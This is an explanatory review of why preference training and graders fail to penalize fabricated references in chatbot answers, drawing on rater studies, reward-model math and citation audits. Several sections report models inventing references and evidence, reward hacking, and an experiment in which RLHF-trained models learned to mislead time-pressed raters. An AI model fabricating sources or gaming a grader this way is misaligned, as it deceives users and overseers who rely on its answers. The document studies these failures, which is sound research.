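# Why preference training and graders fail to penalize fabricated references

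## Fabricated references and how models are trained and graded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a user asks for sources, some of the references they give are to works that do not exist. Researchers have documented this since early 2023, and it continues in newer models.

Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one fabricated reference in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with a 2022 article called "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, pages 351 to 378. The article does not exist, but nearly every part of the reference is plausible. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenage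 mental health, and the other two have published with Schleider. Their real papers share some of the title's words. The journal exists, the volume fits the year, and the pages fit the volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, leads nowhere but begins the way that journal's DOIs do.

Most invented references look real. In an early test of ChatGPT, Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that all the references, real and invented, were in standard APA style, and only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that does not exist. A working link is also weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, checked the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o had attached to invented references and found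 that 21 opened a real article on an unrelated subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, describes such references as nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone looks them up.

### What counts as fabricated, and what it costs to find out

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work, court case or web page that does not exist. This is different from a mistake in citing a real work, which people made long before chatbots. Walters and Wilder treated a cited work as real if they could find a work whose title and authors both matched the citation or nearly did. By that standard, a wrong year, volume or journal in a reference to a real work is a citation error.

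A reference that pairs a real title with the wrong authors is hard to classify. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of the computing education literature, found one whose title and conference were real, but every author was wrong and no paper in the proceedings began on the page given. The audit classes it as fabricated, which seems right because the people listed never wrote a work with that title.

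An *unsupported citation* is a separate failure in which the source exists but does not support the claim attached to it. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, reports that research tools that retrieve real papers and verify each citation with code almost never fabricate references. They still make small metadata errors and cite real papers for claims those papers do not support.

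An *existence check*, which establishes whether a cited work is real, takes much less work than a *support check*, which establishes whether the work supports the claim. A title and an author are usually enough to find a work in existing catalogues. For a support check, someone has to get the source, find the relevant passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, rank citation lookup among the easiest problems in detecting false model output and consider reliable detection of misused real sources still unsolved.

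Checking a reference still takes some effort. When *Nature*'s journalists examined 100 suspicious publications by hand, they tried each reference's link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the archives of the cited journal. For 13 of the 100, they still could not determine whether every reference was real, in some cases because the journal was regional and not in English. Software can do much of this checking, but it also makes errors. A person paid to compare two chatbot answers with ten references each would have to repeat the procedure twenty times before judging them.

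### How many there are

Zhao and colleagues measured how many fabricated references reach the scholarly record. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, which included preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program matched 95.1% of the cited titles to an index built from two large bibliographic databases. A small language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as news items, which left 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up badly extracted titles and searching again reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited the same work.

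Many of the references that remained unmatched are not fabricated. Some cite works that are in no database, and others have titles too garbled to match. The method therefore can't show whether any single reference is fabricated. It relies on the unmatched rate having been fairly steady until late 2022, and uses the later excess over that baseline as the estimate of fabrication. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Assuming the trend held to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimated that these four collections would have 146,932 invented references for 2025.

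The estimate is an extrapolated excess, so it can't be precise to six digits, but its known biases mostly make it too low. The search is by title, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. The Google Scholar step also accepts an invented title once enough papers have copied it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. The link to language models is indirect, resting on the timing and on a correlation across arXiv subfields (r = 0.44) between signs of AI-assisted writing and the rate of unmatched references. Many papers have a few invented references and hardly any have mostly invented ones, which fits authors who accept a model's suggestions without looking each one up.

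Counts of affected papers vary more. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It found a reference to a non-existent paper in one of every 2,828 PubMed-indexed papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Naddaf and Quill confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of some 4,000 publications from 2025, about one in 60, and extrapolated that more than 110,000 publications from that year had one. The two rates for 2025 differ by a factor of about seven, but the analyses cover different literatures and apply different rules, so the increase is more certain than the rate. Fortune (2026) reported an increase in courts too, with cases involving false AI-generated content going from two or three a month to around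 five a day within about a year.

All of these figures reflect both how often models fabricate references and how often their users fail to notice. Tests of the models alone measure only the first. In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, although 70% of the book chapters GPT-4 cited did not exist. Those figures are now dated. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of 176 references (19.9%). *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test built on clinical guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, found 195 fabrications among 2,736 references (7.1%).

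These figures should not be read as a trend, because the topics, prompts and access to web search all differ. An earlier test of the small model ChatGPT-4o mini on one of the same surgeons' guidelines had already produced a rate of 7.9%, while *GhostCite* (2026) tests 13 models on a single benchmark and reports rates from 14% to 95%. Still, newer models have clearly done better than GPT-3.5, yet the number of invented references in print has risen over the same years. The obvious explanation is wider use of the models.

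### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build a chatbot in stages and score the model on something different at each stage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual sequence.

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and its penalty grows as the probability it gave the actual next token falls. The text includes many reference lists, from which the model learns how references look and, for works cited often, what they contain. At this stage, the model is predicting references that other people wrote. A wrong digit in a page range counts as one badly predicted token, and the penalty has no separate term for whether a reference the model generated itself would exist.

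Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida and facts about the calendar. All training after pretraining is called *post-training*.

In the next stage, imitation, developers collect example questions with good answers and train the model to make each token of those answers more probable. They use the same next-token penalty as before but apply it only to the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models.

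*Preference training* replaces the model answer with a comparison. A *grader* sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Graders can be people, known as *raters*, or language models, known as *judges*. Because nobody can grade every answer that a model produces during training, developers first train a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a single score and learns to predict the graders' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a grader prefers A is

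$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance, as do scores of 12 and 11, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the graders' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose two answers differ only in that A cites a real paper and B cites an invented one. If no grader looks up either paper, the choices split evenly and the best-fitting scores are equal, so B is not penalized. If one grader in ten looks up both and chooses A while the others choose at random, A wins 55% of the time and the fitted gap in score is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If half of the graders check, A wins 75% of the time and the gap grows to 1.1. These checks are the only information in the data about whether a cited paper exists.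 Features that graders do notice, such as a fuller or more confident answer, can easily outweigh a gap of 0.2.

Once the reward model is trained, the chatbot generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more likely. Each answer gets a single score, which combines the effect of one invented reference among a dozen with the effects of tone, length, clarity and everything else. (Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the compared pairs, but the information still comes from the graders' choices.) Lambert stresses that the score is only a proxy for what people want and that pushing too hard on it makes models worse. In this outcome, called *reward hacking*, the model scores well on the measure used in training but does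 worse at what the measure stands for.

The newest stage still uses reinforcement learning but changes the source of the reward. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, so no reward model is needed to predict a grader's preferences. Tülu 3 applied this to about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to training its R1 model, then added a final round that combined checked problems with preference reward models. Several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and merge their skills into one. Because the reward depends on passing the check, an invented reference in the explanation does not affect the score if the check covers only the final answer.

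The reason fabrication survives training and grading is disputed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, sets out two broad positions, one about rewards and one about capability. The simplest version of the reward explanation is that raters seldom look references up, so an invented one passes for a real one and training does not penalize it. A stronger version holds that graders favour answers for having references at all, so inventing them is rewarded. A third version attributes fabrication to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Benchmarks give no credit for *abstention* (saying "I don't know" or leaving a reference out), so a guess can only help. The capability explanation is that the model never learned the reference or cannot retrieve it, and writes the most plausible substitute. If so, fabrication should depend on how hard a reference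 is to produce, whatever the graders reward.

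## The view that raters do not check references

The simplest explanation for why fabricated references survive preference training is that raters do not look references up. An invented reference then passes for a real one, so the preference data do not record which sources exist. More training on the same data cannot supply that information.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, give a reason to expect that raters will not check references. Raters look for shortcuts, so they tend to judge an answer by qualities they can see at once, such as fluency, and give less weight to anything that takes effort to verify. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an answer's correctness from a hurried rater's approval of it, and both from the reward model's imitation of that approval. RLHF (reinforcement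 learning from human feedback, the usual name for preference training with a reward model) improves correctness only as far as hurried approval depends on it, and approval of a well-formed citation may hardly depend on whether the citation is correct.

### How much checking would be enough

Even occasional checking favors an answer that cites a real paper over one that cites an invented paper. But a model that does not know a suitable paper can only invent one or answer without references, so whether training discourages invention depends on which of those two answers raters prefer.

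As an illustration, suppose that raters check references with probability c and always reject an answer when they find that its references are invented. When they do not check, they prefer it to an honest answer without references with probability a. The fabricated answer then wins a share of comparisons equal to

$$P(\text{fabricated answer wins}) = (1-c)\,a$$

It loses more often than it wins only if

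$$c > 1-\frac{1}{2a}$$

If a is 0.6, raters have to check more than 17% of the time, and if a is 0.75, more than 33%. If a is exactly one half, any checking is enough. So if raters don't check, invented references go unpenalized, but they are rewarded only if raters also prefer answers with references, which is a separate claim.

If a = 0.75 and raters check one comparison in ten, the fabricated answer wins 67.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gives a reward gap of ln(0.675/0.325), or about 0.73, in its favour. With no checking the gap would be 1.10, so this much checking removes about a third of the incentive to fabricate. If raters checked half the time, the gap would be 0.51 against the fabricated answer.

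Strictly, c is the probability that a rater catches an invented reference, which can be much lower than the probability that the rater checks any references. If one of an answer's ten references is invented, a rater who looks up one at random catches it 10% of the time, and would need to look up four to exceed the 33% threshold. If all ten are invented, looking up any one of them is enough. Light checking should therefore discourage inventing a whole list much more than inventing an occasional reference among real ones.

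### What developers ask raters to do

No developer appears to have published how often its raters open a cited link or search for a cited title, so outsiders cannot quantify c. Some rater instructions and time limits are public, but most date from 2021 to 2023, and current practice could be quite different.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT's reward model on their rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. Raters have the source text at hand in those tasks, and this view predicts an improvement when checking is easy. However, InstructGPT had also learned from example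 answers, which may account for some of the improvement.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest public account of a rating procedure. It describes an OpenAI system that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers. Software recorded the title, domain and text of each quotation, so the system's references always pointed to pages it had visited. Nakano and colleagues considered independent research difficult and subjective, so they wanted the passages to let raters judge accuracy without it.

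Raters compared two answers at a time. For each answer, they read the text and its quoted passages, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the sources supported each claim. They then gave an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average. The 56 contractors, most of whom had a degree, produced around 21,500 comparisons, or about 3,600 hours of work. For most of the project, however, raters could skip every step except the verdict in nine comparisons out of ten, and training used only the verdict.

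Even under these conditions, Nakano and colleagues found that raters had trouble spotting subtle fabrications. In a separate test comparing WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, they removed WebGPT's references and hired new raters. They warned these raters about fabricated information and asked them to search for any claim that was not obvious, but told them not to click any URLs. A rater who followed these instructions could still search for the title of a cited work but could not find out where its link led.

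Google's raters had less time. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that people rating Bard, then Google's chatbot, had deadlines as short as three minutes. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and they assessed answers on subjects from drug doses to state law without specific expertise. Google asked them to judge whether answers contained verifiable evidence, but for misleading content it told them to rely on what they knew or on a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, a film's wrong release year was treated as a minor fault in an answer about Michael Jackson.

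Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* also reports that raters had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, which some said was too little time to research which answer was better. Android Authority reported that Google told people rating Gemini, Bard's successor, to rate the parts they understood when a prompt was outside their expertise, and to note that they had done so.

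Google told Bloomberg that some of the raters who worried about accuracy may have been assessing tone or presentation instead. It also said that ratings do not directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways of improving accuracy. The leaked guidelines therefore cover only some of Google's checking.

Still, the time limits restricted how many references those raters could have checked. At an optimistic one minute per lookup, checking two answers with ten references each would take twenty minutes, twice as long as WebGPT's raters spent on a whole comparison. A rater with three minutes, who also has to read both answers, could look up one or two references.

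### What raters miss when they are short of time

Hosking and colleagues measured how much factual errors count in people's judgements. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Inattention doesn't explain this, because the crowdworkers gave lower ratings to deliberately mismatched texts more than 97% of the time.

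In a further experiment, the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously and checked a subset of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, especially in the assertive texts. The researchers found fewer errors than usual in the cautious texts, but the crowdworkers thought there were more. None of the tasks asked for references, so the study can't be used to estimate c, but it showed raters giving little weight to errors that take effort to find.

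Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards that imitate raters like these. In one task, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model built for this task from people's verdicts on similar arguments. In a separate run, they used a more general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. In the other task, a small coding model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests.

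People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the language had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Participants generally earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rater error before training | Rater error after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
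|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but raters approved of their outputs more often. When the models were trained with the task-specific reward, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become less diligent. But a typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read, so they could not have read it all.

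The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training. The inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, and people found them more convincing afterwards. In one example, about the economics of open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. The models produced false quotations and figures, not references to non-existent works. Wen and colleagues describe examples without counting them, so the study does not show whether training made invention more frequent.

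Later work has weakened the result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task received the passage. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which for about 86% to 88% of the questions did not contain enough information to determine the answer. On those questions, the model could do no better than guess and make up support for the guess, and the reward model could not penalize the made-up support.

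Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward, this time with a newer Llama model, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the version with the task-specific reward, which had produced the largest rise in rater error.

In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, an earlier version of the critique, Wen's team defended withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model. They said they had meant to imitate real supervision, in which people with limited time cannot check long articles. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned this choice. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

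The objection seems right about the size of the effect. The experiment still fairly illustrates that a grader without access to the source does not penalize invented quotations. But the model also lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the repaired version fixed both problems at once. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the trouble came from the grader's inability to check and how much came from the model's missing information, which is where the reward and capability explanations disagree.

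### Whether better raters would solve the problem

Developers could respond by hiring experts, giving them more time and showing them the sources. People can check references under those conditions. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' passage task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. WebGPT's raters could compare claims with sources in ten minutes because the passages were in front of them. But Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this arrangement rewarded the model for picking passages that raters would find convincing, even if those passages misrepresented the evidence as a whole.

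Raters with expertise and access to sources may still not open them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found that raters with doctoral-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list, which a reader can notice without opening a source. They warn that experts also judge citations by shortcuts, and recommend explicit criteria and tools that display the relevant passages.

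Checking references is more affordable than the three-minute deadlines suggest. Looking up twenty references in each of 21,500 comparisons, the number collected for WebGPT, would take about 7,200 hours at a minute each. At $14 an hour, that is around $100,000. Even if expert pay and slower lookups multiplied the cost by ten, a leading developer could afford it. Lack of time explains why an individual contractor doesn't check references, but not why the developer doesn't arrange for someone to do it.

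A harder problem is that a careful rater's verdict reaches the chatbot only through the reward model. WebGPT's reward model received the quoted passages as well as the answer, but a reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer. It then has to predict from the text alone whether a rater would have found the references real. It may recognize well-known works from its pretraining, but it has little information about obscure ones.

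Suppose that it cannot tell real references from invented ones at all, and that a share f of the answers with references are fabricated. Against honest answers without references, real ones win with probability a and fabricated ones with probability (1 − c)a, if a successful check earns a real reference no extra credit. The reward model can only fit the average:

$$P(\text{answer with references wins}) = a\,(1-fc)$$

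Suppose a is 0.75, f is 0.2, and raters check every reference, so that c is 1. Answers with references still win 60% of the time, and the reward model scores all of them, including those with fabricated references, about 0.41 higher than answers without. The fabricated share would have to exceed a third before the reward model scored answers with references lower, and it would then score those with real references lower too. More diligent raters would therefore achieve little unless the reward model could also look references up or already had information about the cited works.

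## The view that graders reward answers for having references

Invented references go unpenalized because graders don't check them. The stronger view is that invented references earn a reward, because graders favour answers with references, whether or not the references are sound.

To test this view directly, a researcher would show graders pairs of answers that are identical except that one has invented references and the other has none. The evidence on human raters is less direct. Large collections of votes record real choices, but the answers differ in many ways at once. Two experiments varied only the references, but they asked people how much they trusted an answer, not which of two answers they preferred. Tests on model judges come closer to the direct test, and their results vary considerably from model to model.

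### Votes from the public

Search Arena is a public site where a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and votes for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes that the site collected over seven weeks in spring 2025, covering 13 models. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, with added terms for features of the answers:

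$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = (s_A-s_B)+\sum_k \beta_k d_k$$

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, d_k is the normalized difference between the two answers in feature k, and β_k is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time. Length had a weight of 0.334, which corresponds to 58%. A reward model that learned the citation weight exactly would score an answer one unit ahead in citations about 0.2 higher. A real paper gains roughly the same advantage over an invented one when one grader in ten looks both up.

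A further analysis tested whether a citation had to support its claim for voters to reward it. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters appeared to reward both about equally. The weight for contradicting citations was not statistically significant.

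This is the best-known evidence for the stronger view, but it has two large gaps. One is that the irrelevant citations were mostly *unsupported citations*, not fabricated references. Miroyan and colleagues describe cases in which the model cited a loosely related page, invented a connection between the page and the claim, or drew an inference that went slightly beyond the page's content. To notice these faults, a voter would have to check whether the page supports the claim, whereas checking whether a reference exists is enough to catch an invented one.

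The other gap is that the analysis is purely correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with more citations may also be a better answer. One model came in two versions that took in different amounts of web content, and the version that took in more won 63.9% of its comparisons, against 57.6% for the other. Versions that take in more also cite more. The terms for model strength account for average differences between versions, but not for differences between answers from the same model. If a model cites more when its search goes well, voters could be rewarding the better search.

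Holding the number of citations fixed, voters were slightly more likely to choose answers that cited programming sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia. This fits the idea that people judge citations by what is visible at a glance, since a reader can see a site's name without opening the link.

The same study compared answers with and without web search, which is a closer test of whether raters prefer answers with references to answers without them. The researchers entered a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without search into Search Arena, against models that could search and cite. Voters preferred the searching model 126 times and the one without search 90 times, with 99 ties. Leaving out ties, the searching models won 58% of the time. If that figure reflected references alone, raters would have to catch fabricated references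 about 14% of the time to cancel the advantage.

It probably does not reflect references alone, since a model that searches also has more recent information. In a companion test on the general Chatbot Arena site, Gemini with search faced Gemini without it, and the researchers hid the citations to keep them from swaying votes. The searching version won 143 times, lost 156 times and tied 245 times, which is no significant difference. The hidden citations may not explain the change, because the two sites attract different questions and the opponents were different too. On requests to look up a fact, voters preferred the searching version even with its citations hidden.

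### Votes from researchers

Researchers voting on answers about scientific literature behaved differently. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a site with the same design and recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task. The data now include 20,832 votes. For each question, the site retrieved up to 30 passages from papers, gave the same passages to both models, and removed most formatting from their answers. As in Search Arena, a language model labelled the citations, but it put irrelevant and contradicting citations in a single category.

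| Feature of the answer | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (counted above) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The number of citations hardly mattered to these researchers, and unsound citations counted against an answer about as much as sound ones counted for it. If all graders behaved like this, padding answers with citations that do not fit would lower a model's grades.

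Hou and colleagues examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes in more detail, along with 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a set of research questions whose answers 31 annotators with doctoral-level training had compared. Raters in both sets could open the cited sources, but the data do not show how often they did. Hou and colleagues used mixed-effects models, a form of regression that estimates a feature's overall effect while allowing for variation between groups, such as subjects or pairs of language models. They controlled for the answers' length and how much of their content was unique.

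They separated the number of citations from their *diversity*, which they defined as

$$D = -\sum_{j} q_j \log_2 q_j$$

where q_j is the share of an answer's citations that go to source j, and the sum runs over every source it cites. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites the same four papers twice each has twice as many citations but still has a diversity of 2.

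Raters preferred answers with more diverse citations but fewer of them. In the SciArena votes, an increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, and the same increase in the number of citations with a 3.5-point lower chance. In ResearchQA, the chance was 11.7 points higher for diversity and 6.5 points lower for number.

The regression estimates the effect of the number of citations with diversity held fixed. At a fixed diversity, extra citations largely mean citing the same sources again, which readers may well find tiresome. The result therefore doesn't show that researchers dislike long reference lists, which would remove much of the incentive to invent references. A model that adds an invented paper to a list of four real ones raises the number of citations from four to five, but it also raises the diversity from 2 to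 2.32. The higher number should lose the answer votes and the higher diversity should gain them, and the published effects do not show which change is larger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did not separate out diversity, which may explain why they found a slightly positive weight for the number of citations in much the same votes.

In ResearchQA, where answers had numbered citations, raters disliked mismatches between the text and the reference list. A mismatch was a number with no entry in the list, or an entry that no number pointed to. A one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. Hou and colleagues suggest that invented citations could be one cause of a mismatch.

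But a mismatch doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist. A real paper can be in the reference list without being numbered in the text, and a stray "[7]" in an answer with six references may be a numbering mistake. The more important problem for training is that an invented reference can have both a number and a matching entry, so this check would miss it. Penalizing mismatches would at most teach a model to make its numbers and entries match.

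The estimate is also fragile. It rests on 169 comparisons, all between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one model made more mismatches and also wrote worse answers in other ways, the regression could wrongly attribute some of that model's losses to the mismatches.

### Why the two groups of voters might differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation for the opposite results on irrelevant citations. Researchers asking about their own field may recognize a cited paper and know that it doesn't support the answer's claim. They also seem to vote more consistently. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged 400 SciArena pairs, they agreed with the original voter 82% of the time. Excluding ties, three expert annotators agreed with the original Search Arena voters on 68% of a sample of 100, although only the voters knew exactly what they had wanted from their question.

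Voters' different responses to the number of citations may have more to do with how the sites work. Search Arena's models run their own searches, so a longer list of sources can be a sign that one model found more. In SciArena both models write from the same passages, so a longer list mostly shows that one cited more of what it was given. A voter who cared only about research quality would have reason to favour more citations in Search Arena but little reason to in SciArena.

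Labelling could also explain part of the gap. SciArena's negative weight covers irrelevant and contradicting citations together, and researchers may have penalized the contradictions but tolerated the irrelevant citations. Search Arena gave contradictions a separate weight. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

Developers use both experts and ordinary users as graders, so both results are relevant. The SciArena result counts against the claim that people in general reward references regardless of quality. But people may still reward references whose faults they cannot see. Even an expert may not notice that a paper is invented if it has a plausible title and familiar authors.

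### Experiments on trust

All of the evidence from votes is correlational, and most of the unsound citations in it point to real sources. Chatbots with search cite pages they have retrieved, so voters rarely judge a reference to a work that doesn't exist. Two randomized experiments help with these problems, but they measure trust instead of preference.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI-written search summaries on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some saw the text with references and links, and others saw it without. Those who saw references were randomly given either valid ones or ones that were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, complete,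 unbiased and trustworthy the answer was, and how willing they were to share it with a friend.

Participants trusted answers with references more and were more willing to share them. References were assigned at random, so better research or better writing cannot explain the result. The links were clickable, and participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw the same kind of answer without them. Even so, whether the references were valid made no detectable difference to trust or willingness to share.

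This is the best evidence on people for the stronger view, since it includes invented references and measures their effect. But the invalid group also included broken links, so the result does not isolate fabrication. The gain in trust was individually significant for only three of the nine questions: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and policies against inflation. Someone who trusts an answer more would probably also prefer it to a rival, but the experiment did not test this, because participants rated one answer at a time.

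Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 participants ask ten questions of their own. A chatbot replied in up to three sentences, with zero, one, or five citations. Some participants saw citations that were top search results for the answer, while others saw web pages the system had found for someone else's question. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

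Citations raised trust here too, even when they were random, though random ones raised it less than valid ones. This result may differ from Li and Aral's because the faults were easier to see. A random citation links to a page about a different question, and the web address often shows the mismatch. An invented reference usually names a topic, authors and a journal that fit the question, so its effect on trust should be closer to that of the invalid references in the larger experiment than to that of these random ones.

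One citation raised trust as much as five. In Search Arena, however, answers with more citations tended to get more votes. This may be because voters there saw two answers side by side and could compare the number of citations, while participants in the trust study saw only one answer. If the finding about trust carries over to grading, graders mainly reward an answer for having any reference at all, which gives a model little reason to invent a long list.

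The experiment also recorded how often participants checked citations. They moved the mouse over a citation, which showed its web address, in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Looking up a paper takes much more effort than this. Paid raters work under different instructions, so the figure is only a rough guide to what they do. When participants did check random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Checking may have removed the trust that citations add, or the people who checked may already have been suspicious. Ding and colleagues generally favour the second explanation and treat a check as a sign of low trust.

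### How judges respond to references

Developers often use model judges because they are cheaper than people. Like a reward model, a judge can usually rely only on the text it is given and its training. Judges also make different choices from experts. On a benchmark of 2,000 SciArena pairs, the best judge that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested agreed with the experts 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

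Hou and colleagues gave four openly available judges the same pairs of answers that researchers had compared. On the SciArena pairs, all four preferred diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. Their preferences for the number of citations differed. Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically to grade, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer for each additional standard deviation in citation count, while two of the others showed no significant preference. On the ResearchQA pairs, the judges did not share people's strong dislike of mismatches between an answer's text and its reference list.

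These are correlations, like the human results, so the researchers also changed the references themselves. For each ResearchQA pair, they picked one answer at random and damaged only its reference list. They changed the publication years to future years or to wrong past years, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped the web addresses between references. Changing the years in either way or shuffling the titles made all four judges less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses reduced that likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for two of the judges.

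The test is directly relevant to grading because the judges were choosing between whole answers. It shows that they do not reward references regardless of whether the references are intact. But shuffled titles are visibly garbled, while most invented references look fine. Swapping addresses resembles fabrication more closely, since GPT-4o's invented references often linked to real but unrelated articles, and this change affected the judges least. The judges also reacted more to wrong past years than to future years, although a future year is obviously impossible. Hou and colleagues conclude that judges are sensitive to such changes, but leave open to what extent the judges assess whether a citation is valid.

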